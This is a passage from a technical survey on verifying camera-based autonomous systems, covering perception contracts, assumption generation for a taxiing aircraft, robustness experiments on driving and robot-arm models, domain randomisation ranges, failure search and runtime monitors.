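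Gaaloul and colleagues tested their method on models from Lockheed Martin and part of a satellite control system. They also identify a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. For the lane-keeping car, $|e| \le 0.5$ is sound because every error it permits is harmless, but it excludes many other harmless errors. The condition $|e| \le 1$ covers more of them but is unsound. An engineer who needs a proof must put soundness first, but one trying to understand a failed test may learn more from a formula that is only nearly sound.

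### Finding the weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates the calculation for systems with a finite number of states. Its example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

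The method needs models of the controller and of the aircraft's motion, but none of the camera or the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the system would be safe with perfect perception, because otherwise no assumption about the network could help. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Combine the models with an error state that stands for any violation of the requirement. Choose which events the assumption may mention, such as true positions and estimates, and hide the rest.
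2. Work backwards from the error state. If the system can move from some state to an error without any further estimate, count that state as an error too, because perception can no longer prevent the violation.
3. Merge states that the visible events cannot tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, count the whole group as an error.
4. Add a harmless "anything goes" state for sequences of events that the controller and aircraft can never produce, so that the assumption does not forbid them needlessly.
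5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that when the assumption can include both true positions and estimates, it is the weakest possible, meaning that a camera and network satisfy it if and only if the whole modelled system meets the requirement.

In the coarsest version, the distance has three bands (left, centre and right) and so does the heading (left, straight and right). If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the assumption permits three estimates: "right and pointing right", "right and pointing straight", and "centre and pointing right". All three make the controller turn left. The network can therefore misjudge the aircraft's distance from the line by several metres without danger, as long as it estimates the heading correctly. As in the lane-keeping calculation, an error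 matters only if it leads to the wrong steering command.

Engineers can turn the assumption into rules of this kind for every position and test the network against them one labelled image at a time. The rules are stricter than the weakest assumption, but they do not require the network to be perfectly accurate.

The true position is unavailable during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also generated an assumption that uses only estimates. In the coarsest version, this assumption had seven states. In the finest, where the network had 303 possible outputs, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. A laptop computed this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

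An estimate-only assumption works for this aircraft because, in the model, each command moves it to exactly one next position. Anyone who knows the starting position and the commands can therefore calculate where the aircraft is. The seven states of the smallest assumption correspond to the seven positions that the modelled aircraft can reach.

The lane-keeping car does not have this advantage. Suppose it starts exactly in the middle of the lane and a program receives only the estimates. The program can calculate every steering correction, but an unknown push can also move the car by up to 0.1 metres at each step. After ten steps, or half a second at 20 images a second, the true offset can differ from the calculated one by a metre in either direction. From the eleventh step, no sequence of estimates can guarantee that the car meets the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption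 with fewer visible events is generally stricter and can be empty, and here it would be.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they rely on tests and a runtime monitor that stops the system when the estimates violate it. To find out how often that would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In one version, the network placed the aircraft in the centre band 68% of the time when it was actually in the left band. They calculated that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the aircraft taxies for longer, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate network. The safety proof therefore covers an aircraft that the monitor will eventually stop. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway needs a safer response.

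### Perception contracts

The TaxiNet assumption does not depend on how the network actually behaves. A *perception contract* does. It is a bound on the errors of a perception component, for given states and environments, that is sufficient to prove the whole system safe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a rule $M$ that assigns a set of permitted estimates to every true state, and require two properties:

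- **Conformance:** in the chosen states and environments, every estimate that the component produces is in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if the worst permitted estimate arrives at each step.

For the lane-keeping car, the weakest condition permits estimates from $2y - 1.8$ to $2y + 1.8$. Suppose that in daylight the network's estimates are never more than 0.2 metres below the true offset $y$ or 0.5 metres above it. The contract "between $y - 0.2$ and $y + 0.5$" then has both properties, because it allows every estimate the network makes in daylight and lies inside the weakest condition for every offset up to 1 metre.

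In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) built contracts for a simulated electric car on a 4-metre lane and for a robot that drives between rows of crops. A learning program proposed a decision tree as the contract, which permitted the errors seen on training images. A constraint solver then looked for a permitted error that would break the safety proof. If it found one, it returned it as a counterexample and the learning program tried again.

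Astorga and colleagues used an invariant in their safety proof, a condition that every step must preserve. At first, it required that the car's combined offset and heading error never grow. This works with perfect perception, but a car very close to the centre line will sometimes get an estimate that puts it on the wrong side, and steering on that estimate moves it slightly outwards. No realistic network could satisfy the invariant, even though the car was in no danger. They therefore dropped the condition for cars that were close to the centre and well aligned. Engineers who derive an assumption from a needlessly strict requirement may wrongly conclude that their network is unusable.

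In the experiment, the network also failed often when the car was near the edge and facing away from the lane, and the controller steered the car off the road. For these positions, the contracts covered only the safe images. A car that starts mid-lane may never reach such a position, but the system could start in one if a driver switches it on while drifting.

Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that conformance is the weak point. A solver can prove correctness because equations describe the controller and the car's motion. Nobody can write equations that specify which images correspond to which true positions, so engineers can only test conformance on samples.

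### Searching for safe environments with DAREPC

A contract that covers every kind of weather may have to permit such large errors that the safety proof fails. Li, Yang and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAREPC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts) that narrows the environment until the proof succeeds. Its main inputs are the system's possible starting states, a range of environments, one nominal environment in which the system is known to work, the requirement, and the perception software, which it can run but does not analyse. The user also chooses what share of estimates the contract should contain, and how certain this should be. The algorithm works as follows:

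1. Sample states and environments, run the perception software on them, and fit a contract that contains the desired share of its estimates.
2. Take a set of starting states and calculate every state the system could reach if perception produced any estimate that the contract permits.
3. If at some moment all the reachable states violate the requirement, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If only some of them do, split the starting states into two smaller sets. Remove the environments with the largest perception errors, keeping the nominal one, and fit a new contract.
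5. Repeat until no set of starting states remains to be checked, then report the contract and the remaining environments.

The algorithm is guaranteed to terminate if the fitted contracts converge to the software's actual estimates as the set of environments shrinks to the nominal one, and if the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin.

Li, Yang and colleagues applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting more than two kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. The environment had two variables, ambient light strength and sun angle. They asked for a contract that contained 90% of estimates, with a margin of one percentage point and a 0.1% chance of error. This requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

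After 12 rounds, DAREPC found a set of environments in which the calculated paths met the requirement. The aircraft landed safely in all 30 simulations from this set, and violated the requirement in 8 of 10 simulations from the environments DAREPC had removed. When the starting heights ranged from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, DAREPC returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

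The most useful result for anyone who writes operating conditions is that the limits on ambient light and sun angle need to depend on each other. Dim light was generally bad, as expected. But the algorithm also removed a region from the safe set where the ambient light was close to nominal and the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (roughly 14 to 23 degrees), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. With the sun at the same angle and only about half as much ambient light, the system worked because the sun made up for the dimness. Separate limits for light and sun angle would therefore either permit the glare or exclude safe conditions.

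In the other case, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in fog and changing light. Its perception was so sensitive that Li, Yang and colleagues required the contract to contain only 70% of estimates. After 23 rounds, the algorithm found a safe region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulated flights inside the region succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

The proof needs the contract to contain every estimate, so a contract that contains 90% or 70% of them cannot support the proof as it stands. In the 30 safe landings, the contract contained 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates, which is a good rate but leaves about 14 estimates per landing outside the contract. One aircraft also left the calculated set of paths. The landings succeeded because isolated bad estimates did little harm, but the theorem does not cover such estimates. The 30 successes are evidence separate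 from the proof, and by themselves they rule out only a failure rate above about 10%, with 95% confidence.

Li, Yang and colleagues state that their results apply only if states and environments occur with the same frequencies in operation as in the samples. A distribution shift, such as fresh rubber marks over a runway's key points, can therefore invalidate the 90% figure even when the light and the sun stay within their limits.

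### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state. On the road, a car has only the estimate and must infer the true state. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to turn an estimate into a set that probably contains the true value. The training penalised large sets, since a set of every possible value would always be correct but useless. On test data, the set missed the true value less than 0.2% of the time. A real quadcopter using these sets landed safely on a pad, which it failed to do using the estimate alone.

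*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) adds a rule for choosing from the set. The program infers which true states could have produced the current estimate, picks the riskiest, and gives the controller the measurements that would be correct for that state.

Under the daylight contract for the lane-keeping car, an estimate of 0.9 metres means the true offset is between 0.4 and 1.1 metres. The car has stayed within its limit so far, which narrows the range to between 0.4 and 1 metre. The program picks 1 metre, and the controller moves the car 0.5 metres to the left. Before any push, the car is then between 0.1 metres left and 0.5 metres right of the centre, which is safe in every case.

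Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that kept their lane and followed another vehicle. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering programs into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure when the cars used two standard networks to detect vehicles and lanes. All 45 failures occurred in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and the corrected cars took on average 2.8% longer than cars with perfect perception.

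In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the inferred set at some point, so the contract did not conform. Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to this. However, nine of the 12 involved the same steering program, and another had no failures with the same networks. How much perception error a car can tolerate evidently also depends on its controller, as the lane-keeping calculation suggests.

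The method also needs states to be ordered by risk so that any action safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for following a car, because braking hard enough for a gap of 20 metres is also enough for 30. It can fail for lane keeping. If the true offset could be anywhere from 0.6 metres left of the centre to 1 metre right, the riskiest state is 1 metre right, and the correction for that state moves the car 0.5 metres to the left. A car that was 0.6 metres left would end up 1.1 metres left. In lane keeping, choosing the action for the riskiest state is therefore safe only when it is fairly certain which side of the centre the car is on.

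### Carrying a proof into a new environment

Contracts can stop conforming when the environment changes, so engineers need a way to check whether an old proof still applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this with intervals of probability. The method divides the possible states into small tiles and records how often perception produces each estimate in each tile. If the lane-keeping network reports "right of centre" in 90 of 100 images from one tile, the model uses a range of about 82% to 95% for the true probability instead of a single value of 90%. The resulting model, an *interval Markov decision process*, represents every system whose probabilities fall within the intervals.

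The method has three steps, each with its own level of certainty:

- **Abstraction:** build the intervals wide enough to contain the true probabilities with confidence $1 - \alpha$.
- **Verification:** calculate the lowest probability of success, $1 - \beta$, among all the systems that fit the intervals.
- **Validation:** collect data in the new environment, and calculate the probability, $1 - \gamma$, that its perception still fits the intervals.

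The final claim is that, with confidence $1 - \gamma$, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to fit but lower the success rate that engineers can prove, so engineers have to choose a width that balances the two.

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. In the original environment the agent always succeeded, while the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. The confidence that the environment still fitted the model was between 65% and 78%. When they added a constant error of 2.45 units or more to the estimates, the agent's success rate fell to 51% or less, and the confidence fell to zero every time.

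This separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because Peper and colleagues left out smaller constant errors. They could not say with certainty whether those environments belonged inside or outside the model. A maker of lane-keeping cars would care most about those cases, such as a slightly dirty lens. The reported confidence is the median over all tiles, so perception may fit the model less well in up to half of them. The theorem that supports the two-layer claim covers a stricter way of combining the tiles than taking the median.

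A further test used images of a small car that must gain enough speed to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues proved a success rate of 99.9% when the car starts close to the goal at top speed. The model needed about 23,000 transitions for only two variables, position and velocity, so this version of the method is still far from being able to handle a car on a real road.

### When the model of the car is wrong

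All these derivations start from equations for how the vehicle moves, so an error in those equations changes the result. Suppose the lane-keeping car has worn tyres and achieves only half of each steering correction. The next offset becomes $y - 0.25(y + e) + w$, and the uniform limit on the perception error drops from 0.8 to 0.6 metres. A network with errors of up to 0.7 metres would pass a test based on the original equation, but the car could still leave its lane.

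If a stronger crosswind lets $w$ reach 0.3 metres, the permitted error drops to 0.4 metres on good tyres. On worn tyres, even a perfect estimate is not enough, because a car 1 metre out can steer back only 0.25 metres while the wind can push it out by 0.3. Delay also reduces the permitted error, by 0.2 metres if the car drifts that far sideways between image and steering.

The published cases use simple motion models. In the TaxiNet study, the aircraft either stays in its distance band or moves to the next one at each step. The printed equations for the landing aircraft omit wind. They also compute the aircraft's next speed from its pitch angle instead of its current speed. This is probably a misprint, but an auditor would want to check which version the software used. An assumption derived from such a model should come with a statement of how closely the real vehicle follows the model. Engineers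 can test that statement on a closed track with accurate positioning, without running the neural network.

### From error limits to weather limits

The condition $|e| \le 0.8$ is about the network, whereas the car's operational design domain is about roads and weather. Connecting the two takes measurements, because no calculation from the requirement can reveal how large the error is in fog. The lane-keeping equation does show which measurements engineers need. If the error is at most $E$ and the push at most $W$ in a given kind of weather, the requirement holds when

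$$E + 2W \le 1.$$

Bad weather can increase both terms. Suppose engineers measure an $E$ of 0.5 and a $W$ of 0.15 metres in light rain, which gives an acceptable 0.8. In heavy rain with wind, they measure 0.6 and 0.25, which gives 1.1. The error of 0.6 is still below the limit of 0.8, so the network would pass a test on its own, but the car could still leave its lane. The engineers testing the camera and those testing the tyres therefore have to compare figures for the same weather.

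DAREPC comes closest to a condition on the environment, because its result is a set of light levels and sun angles, but the light levels are simulator settings. Before an airport could use a lower limit of 0.6 on that scale, someone would have to convert it into a light-meter reading and check that real images taken at that reading cause errors like those in the simulation.

People still choose which conditions to vary, as they do when they compute operating conditions from records. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the factors that matter most. If the experts for the lane-keeping car name only fog and rain, the derived limits will not cover low sun on a wet road.

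## Experiments that change the environment to find unstated assumptions

The calculations for the lane-keeping car were possible because its network outputs an offset, which engineers can compare with the true one. An end-to-end driving network has no such intermediate value, but experiments can still show what it relies on. Engineers keep the task the same, change one condition in the surroundings, and count how often the system fails.

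*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) groups many earlier cases under the name "shortcuts", meaning decision rules that do well on the usual tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but tests with the shapes in any corner showed that it was classifying by corner. The first test could not reveal this because shape and corner always changed together, a problem Horswill had described in 1995. Finding the shortcut requires changing one without the other.

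### Glare and worn paint

Changing one condition at a time can also mislead. Take the figures from the earlier fog example, in which the lane-keeping network needs a contrast of at least 20 between paint and road, and fresh paint has a contrast of 120 and worn paint 60. When the sun is low, its reflection makes the road 50 levels brighter but leaves the paint as it was. Engineers simulate 100 drives in each combination, with these invented results:

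| | No glare | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh paint | Contrast 120, no lane departures | Contrast 70, no lane departures |
| Worn paint | Contrast 60, no lane departures | Contrast 10, 41 lane departures |

An engineer who starts with fresh paint and no glare, and changes one condition at a time, never tests the bottom right cell. After 300 drives without a departure, the engineer would conclude that neither glare nor wear matters. The real assumption is that the paint's contrast minus the glare is at least 20.

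Testing every combination soon requires many tests. Ten conditions with two settings each have 45 pairs of changes and 1,024 combinations in all. Changing all ten at once takes only one more test, but if the system fails, the tester can't tell which changes caused the failure. If it succeeds, some changes may still cause failures on their own, because one change can cancel another. In the DAREPC study, for example, the simulated landing aircraft handled a low sun only in dimmer light.

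### Driving under controlled shifts

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested end-to-end driving in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They varied five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most of their networks on 14 recorded drives past cars on rural roads, on dry summer days.

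They ran 100 episodes for each condition and counted an episode as a success if it lasted the full 200 steps. They also logged collisions and departures from the lane or road. At 30 steps a second, an episode lasts less than seven seconds, so a 90% success rate per episode would be very poor over a whole journey.

The average success rate in changed conditions depended heavily on the type of network. It was 36.9% for a simple fully connected network, 40.4% for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and 57.2% for a vision transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. Giving the transformer 16 consecutive images instead of one lowered its rate to 49.2%. Transformers that received image features from large models already trained on other pictures did best, with rates of 84.0% using DINO, 86.4% using CLIP and 88.5% using BLIP-2.

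Among single changes, going from rural to urban roads and going from day to night each reduced success by about 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and moderate rain reduced it by 7%. Going from autumn to spring reduced it by 85%, but the only autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf describe was trained on a single drive, so the drop may be due more to scarce data than to the change of season.

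The network with BLIP-2 features gave these success rates on dry summer days and nights with cars:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100% (training condition) | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

Unlike in the invented table, the second change here undoes much of the harm from the first. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that urban lighting at night may make edges in the image stand out again. But daytime rain also raised the urban rate, to 80.7%, and street lights do not explain that. The rates may instead differ because the urban recordings show different streets. VISTA works from real drives, so changing "day" to "night" may also change the bends and the parked cars, unless somebody recorded the same street twice. The table is good evidence that this network does badly on the dry urban daytime recordings, but weak evidence of the cause.

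Mallak and Maalouf also report that the same network's success rate hardly falls with additional changes, averaging 89.0%, 87.6% and 89.8% after one, two and three changes. These averages cover five, seven and three environments respectively, and none of the last three is a dry urban day. Excluding dry urban days from every group gives averages of about 96%, 92% and 90%, a steady decline. The transformer without pre-trained features declined more steeply, from 63% to 56% to 49%.

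The comparisons of training conditions need similar care. A transformer trained on snowy winter days succeeded 98% of the time when one factor of the environment changed, against 65% for one trained on summer days. But if the test environments were the ones listed for the BLIP-2 network, only one of them differs from the winter training in a single factor, which is that it has animals instead of cars. Another headline result is a gain of 11.8 percentage points from using 14 recorded drives instead of 5, but it compares 5 spring drives with 14 summer drives. With summer drives in both cases, the gain is 4.8 points, so more than half of the reported gain came with the change of season.

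### Robot arms and moved cameras

Researchers have done more of these experiments on robot arms, where it is easier to keep everything else fixed. They test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions in these tasks and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models under four of the changes.

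| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Starting pose | Lighting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 26.8 |

Most of these models evidently depend on the camera and the arm starting roughly where they were in training. But the size of each drop also depends on the size of the change. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but they moved the camera up to twice as far away, or between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene. There is no common scale for comparing a 40-degree camera move with a given change in lighting, so the table cannot show that camera position matters more than lighting in general.

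A small drop in performance can mean that a system handles a change well or that it never used the changed input. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when its instructions were reworded. Fei and colleagues then gave it no instruction at all, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model still tended to go for the original object. It had been relying on an assumption that nobody would have written down, that each familiar scene comes with one familiar task. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a later benchmark, includes such checks, using missing instructions, random words and instructions from other tasks.

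Similarly, some of the models resist changes in lighting partly because they have a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of cases, but they almost always failed when both cameras were blacked out. An unchanged wrist camera can also make a model look less sensitive to the position of the main camera, so *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocks the wrist view during both training and testing.

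Training on varied scenes removes some assumptions. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings of successful attempts under altered conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes of starting pose.

Newer models still differ widely in which changes they tolerate. On the same benchmark, a model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 65.7% of cases with a moved camera, 60.8% with a changed starting pose, 94.9% with changed lighting and 83.9% with reworded instructions. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% for starting pose, 86.8% for lighting and 91.2% for wording, but only 60.9% for the camera. Another, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), uses a separate planner to handle differences in wording, but succeeds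 only 9.8% of the time when the camera moves. An overall score would hide these differences from someone deciding how rigidly to mount the camera.

These tests all make a single change. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran 400 combinations of task and starting state under each of six changes separately, and then under all six together. With medium-sized changes, in 13.5% of cases OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these two groups are nearly equal in size, comparing overall success rates would suggest that combining the changes made no difference, although more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed.

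For the model VLA-JEPA, three-quarters of the failures under mild combined changes occurred in cases that had passed when each change was tested separately. Some of these outcomes may have changed by chance, because the model chooses its movements partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara got similar rates when they repeated the tests, but chance would also produce similar rates each time. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is more reliable because that model does not choose its movements at random.

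### Ranges of friction, mass and delay

Learned controllers depend on how their surroundings behave physically as much as on how they look. Engineers usually train a walking robot's controller in simulation and vary friction, mass and delay between runs so that it does not depend on one exact value, a method called *domain randomisation*. Each range is in effect an assumption about the world, although papers usually list it as a training setting.

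Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, trained a four-legged robot with added masses from −1 to 3 kg. For another robot, *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a range from −1 to 5 kg and explains that the robot has to carry navigation equipment. A 4 kg load is within the second range but not the first. Because the reason is stated, an auditor can weigh the equipment and check that the range covers it.

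Let $T_\xi$ describe how the simulated robot moves when its physical values are $\xi$, and let $T$ describe how the real robot moves. The implicit assumption is then

$$T = T_\xi \quad \text{for some } \xi \text{ in the randomised ranges.}$$

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this condition to describe two ways to choose ranges badly. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, while ranges that are too broad may make the controller overcautious because it has to cope with robots that will never exist.

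A training range can also be lopsided around the measured value. In *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026) trained a controller to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. They measured the arm's damping, a kind of friction that grows with speed, at 9.4 on their scale, but varied it from 3 to 10 in training. This range included an arm with a third of the measured damping but not one with 10% more. Cold thickens grease and so raises damping, so anyone planning to use the device in a cold room should widen the upper end first.

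### A humanoid outside its ranges

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested what happens beyond such limits. They trained one set of controllers for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kg, with ordinary domain randomisation. Friction and the mass of each body part varied from 0.6 to 1.4 times their normal values, and the delay varied from 0 to 10 milliseconds. For a second set, they kept the random delay but replaced most of the other variations with forces that disturbed the joints. A small neural network computed these forces from the robot's current state, using new random weights in every run.

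In the first test, 2,048 simulated robots had to walk for 20 seconds. Within the training ranges, the ordinary controllers succeeded in 94.1% of runs, so they sometimes failed even when the implicit assumption held. When Cha and colleagues widened the ranges by 10%, the ordinary controllers' success rate fell to 89.5%, and the second method's fell from 99.7% to 98.4%.

The drop of 4.6 points is hard to interpret. If the simulator draws masses evenly from the wider range of 0.56 to 1.44, about nine in ten still fall inside the original training range, so the average includes many values the controllers had trained on. The main text also gives a friction range of 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, which lies inside the training range, while an appendix gives 0.4 to 1.85, so the test may have been milder or harsher than "10% wider" suggests.

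The other tests changed the form of the physics, so no value in the ranges could describe the new conditions. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints, the ordinary controllers' average speed dropped from 0.42 metres per second to zero, while the second method's dropped from 0.83 to 0.36. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all three ordinary controllers fell within six seconds, while the three from the second method kept walking for the full minute. Widening the ranges cannot fix the weakness these tests show in the implicit assumption, because a simulator that treats joints as rigid will never produce a springy joint, however much engineers vary mass and damping.

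Widening the ranges too far can also increase error under normal conditions. The typical error in forward speed fell from 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges to 0.20 with medium ranges, then rose to 0.27 with wide ranges.

Both kinds of controller also kept the real robot walking across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then fitted heavier feet, added batteries and laid down a soft gym mat. The robot fell with every ordinary controller and kept walking with every controller from the second method. This is good evidence that the second method copes better, but because all three changes were made at once, an engineer cannot tell whether the ordinary controllers need a harder floor or a lighter robot. A few more runs on the mat with the original feet and no extra batteries would have helped to separate the effect of the floor from that of the weight.

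### Searching for failing scenes

People choose the settings in all these experiments, but a program can search many more. *SPHINX* (2026) traces the development of such programs for driving. Early tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo searched for inputs that make a system violate a formal requirement. Scenic added a language for describing a scene with ranges and probabilities, such as a pedestrian stepping out 10 to 40 metres ahead. Adaptive stress testing then treated the search as a sequence of decisions and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find likely failures.

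*ScenicRules* (2026) picks values for a scene, simulates the drive and checks it against rules such as avoiding collisions and keeping enough distance. One scene description can produce several kinds of failure, so the results need sorting before anyone infers a condition from them. *Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining failures by what happened, such as another car cutting in or braking. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a single failure, varies the conditions around it, and separates the new drives into those with no failure, those with a different failure, and those whose recorded behaviour suggests the same cause as the original failure.

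Suppose a search finds 150 distinct lane departures for the lane-keeping car. In 120 of them the offset estimate went wrong on a straight road, and in the other 30 the estimate was right but the car ran wide on a sharp bend. A single rule fitted to all 150 would mix up perception and steering, so the engineers treat the groups separately. They take one departure from the larger group, with a paint contrast of 60 and a glare of 50. At least three conditions would exclude it:

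- The glare is below 50.
- The paint contrast is at least 70.
- The contrast minus the glare is at least 20.

The engineers can run new tests to choose between these conditions. The car keeps its lane with fresh paint and a glare of 50, so the first condition is stricter than necessary. It also keeps its lane with worn paint and no glare, so the second is too strict as well. The third condition fits both results, and the engineers can look for its boundary by testing glare levels from 30 to 50 on worn paint. Failures should start just above 40.

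They also need evidence that the condition is sufficient, which a collection of failures cannot provide. They could sample 300 new drives that satisfy it, including many close to the boundary. If none ends in a departure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such drives is below about 1%. The written assumption would then read: "On straight roads, the paint's contrast in clear air exceeds the glare by at least 20 levels." The search results do not show how often a real road breaks this assumption, because the program concentrated its search on bad conditions.

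### Conditions that nobody varied

A search can only vary what its scene description contains. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that conventional randomisation covers a joint's inertia and damping but leaves out static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome to start moving. *CALF* (2026) notes the same omission for delays in the network between a robot and the computer that controls it. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changes eleven properties of a robot's own equipment, such as how strongly the arm responds to commands and how often the controller runs. Training on altered images did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged.

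Tests in simulation can also completely hide a controller's reliance on the simulator's exact physics. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one controller without any randomisation. In simulation it stayed upright about as often as the other controllers, but controllers trained this way made the real bicycle vibrate strongly and fall at once.

Another common unstated assumption is that computation takes no time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators stop the physics while the controller computes its next action. In the driving study, the best result, a success rate of 88.5%, came from the network with BLIP-2 features. Mallak and Maalouf report that this network takes about 2.4 seconds per image and warn that such delays may prevent its use in real time. It could steer 30 times a second in their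 tests only if the simulation paused while it computed. At 30 metres per second, a real car would travel about 70 metres before each new steering command. The success rate therefore depends on an assumption about computing speed that was not among the five factors.

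## Experiments with monitors that run during operation

Tests before release cover only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. A runtime monitor responds to what the car actually meets, but engineers first have to decide what it should check. For the lane-keeping car there are four candidates:

- a written condition on the surroundings, such as rainfall below 2.5 millimetres an hour
- the likeness of the camera image to the training images
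- the reliability of the network's offset estimate
- the safety of the whole closed loop, meaning whether the car will stay in its lane

The four can disagree, as these invented situations show.

| Situation | Written condition | Image like training data | Offset estimate right | Car stays in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of billboard beside the road | Met | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rain of 3 mm an hour on fresh paint | Broken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
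| Half a second of glare on a straight road | Met | No | No | Yes |
| A tar-filled crack that looks like a lane line | Met | Yes | No | No |
| A strong gust on worn tyres | Met | Yes | Yes | No |

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images would raise an alarm at the billboard, even though the network still detects the paint. It would miss the crack, because tar-filled cracks are common in the training images. In the last row the camera and network work correctly, so only a monitor that accounts for wind and tyres could predict the departure.

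Monitors of output reliability can also focus on the worst errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), for instance, describes one that learns from cases where an object detector missed a person.

### Errors that matter to the whole system

Experiments with TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image, produced similar disagreements. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) calculates the starting positions from which the simulated aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds, then trains a detector to recognise images from those positions. The detector learned to flag some views by day but not at night, when lights along the centre line help TaxiNet locate the aircraft and prevent the failure.

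*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares this kind of closed-loop detector with two that monitor only the network. One was trained to recognise large estimation errors, but it flagged positions from which the aircraft stayed on the runway anyway. The other compared five versions of TaxiNet and treated disagreement between them as a warning. Neither predicted runway departures accurately. The closed-loop detector's labels come from a simulation, though, so they are only as good as the model of the aircraft.

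*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) argues that robot designers should generally judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole system. Failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed probably won't affect a delivery drone, but failing to detect a nearby tree may cause it to crash.

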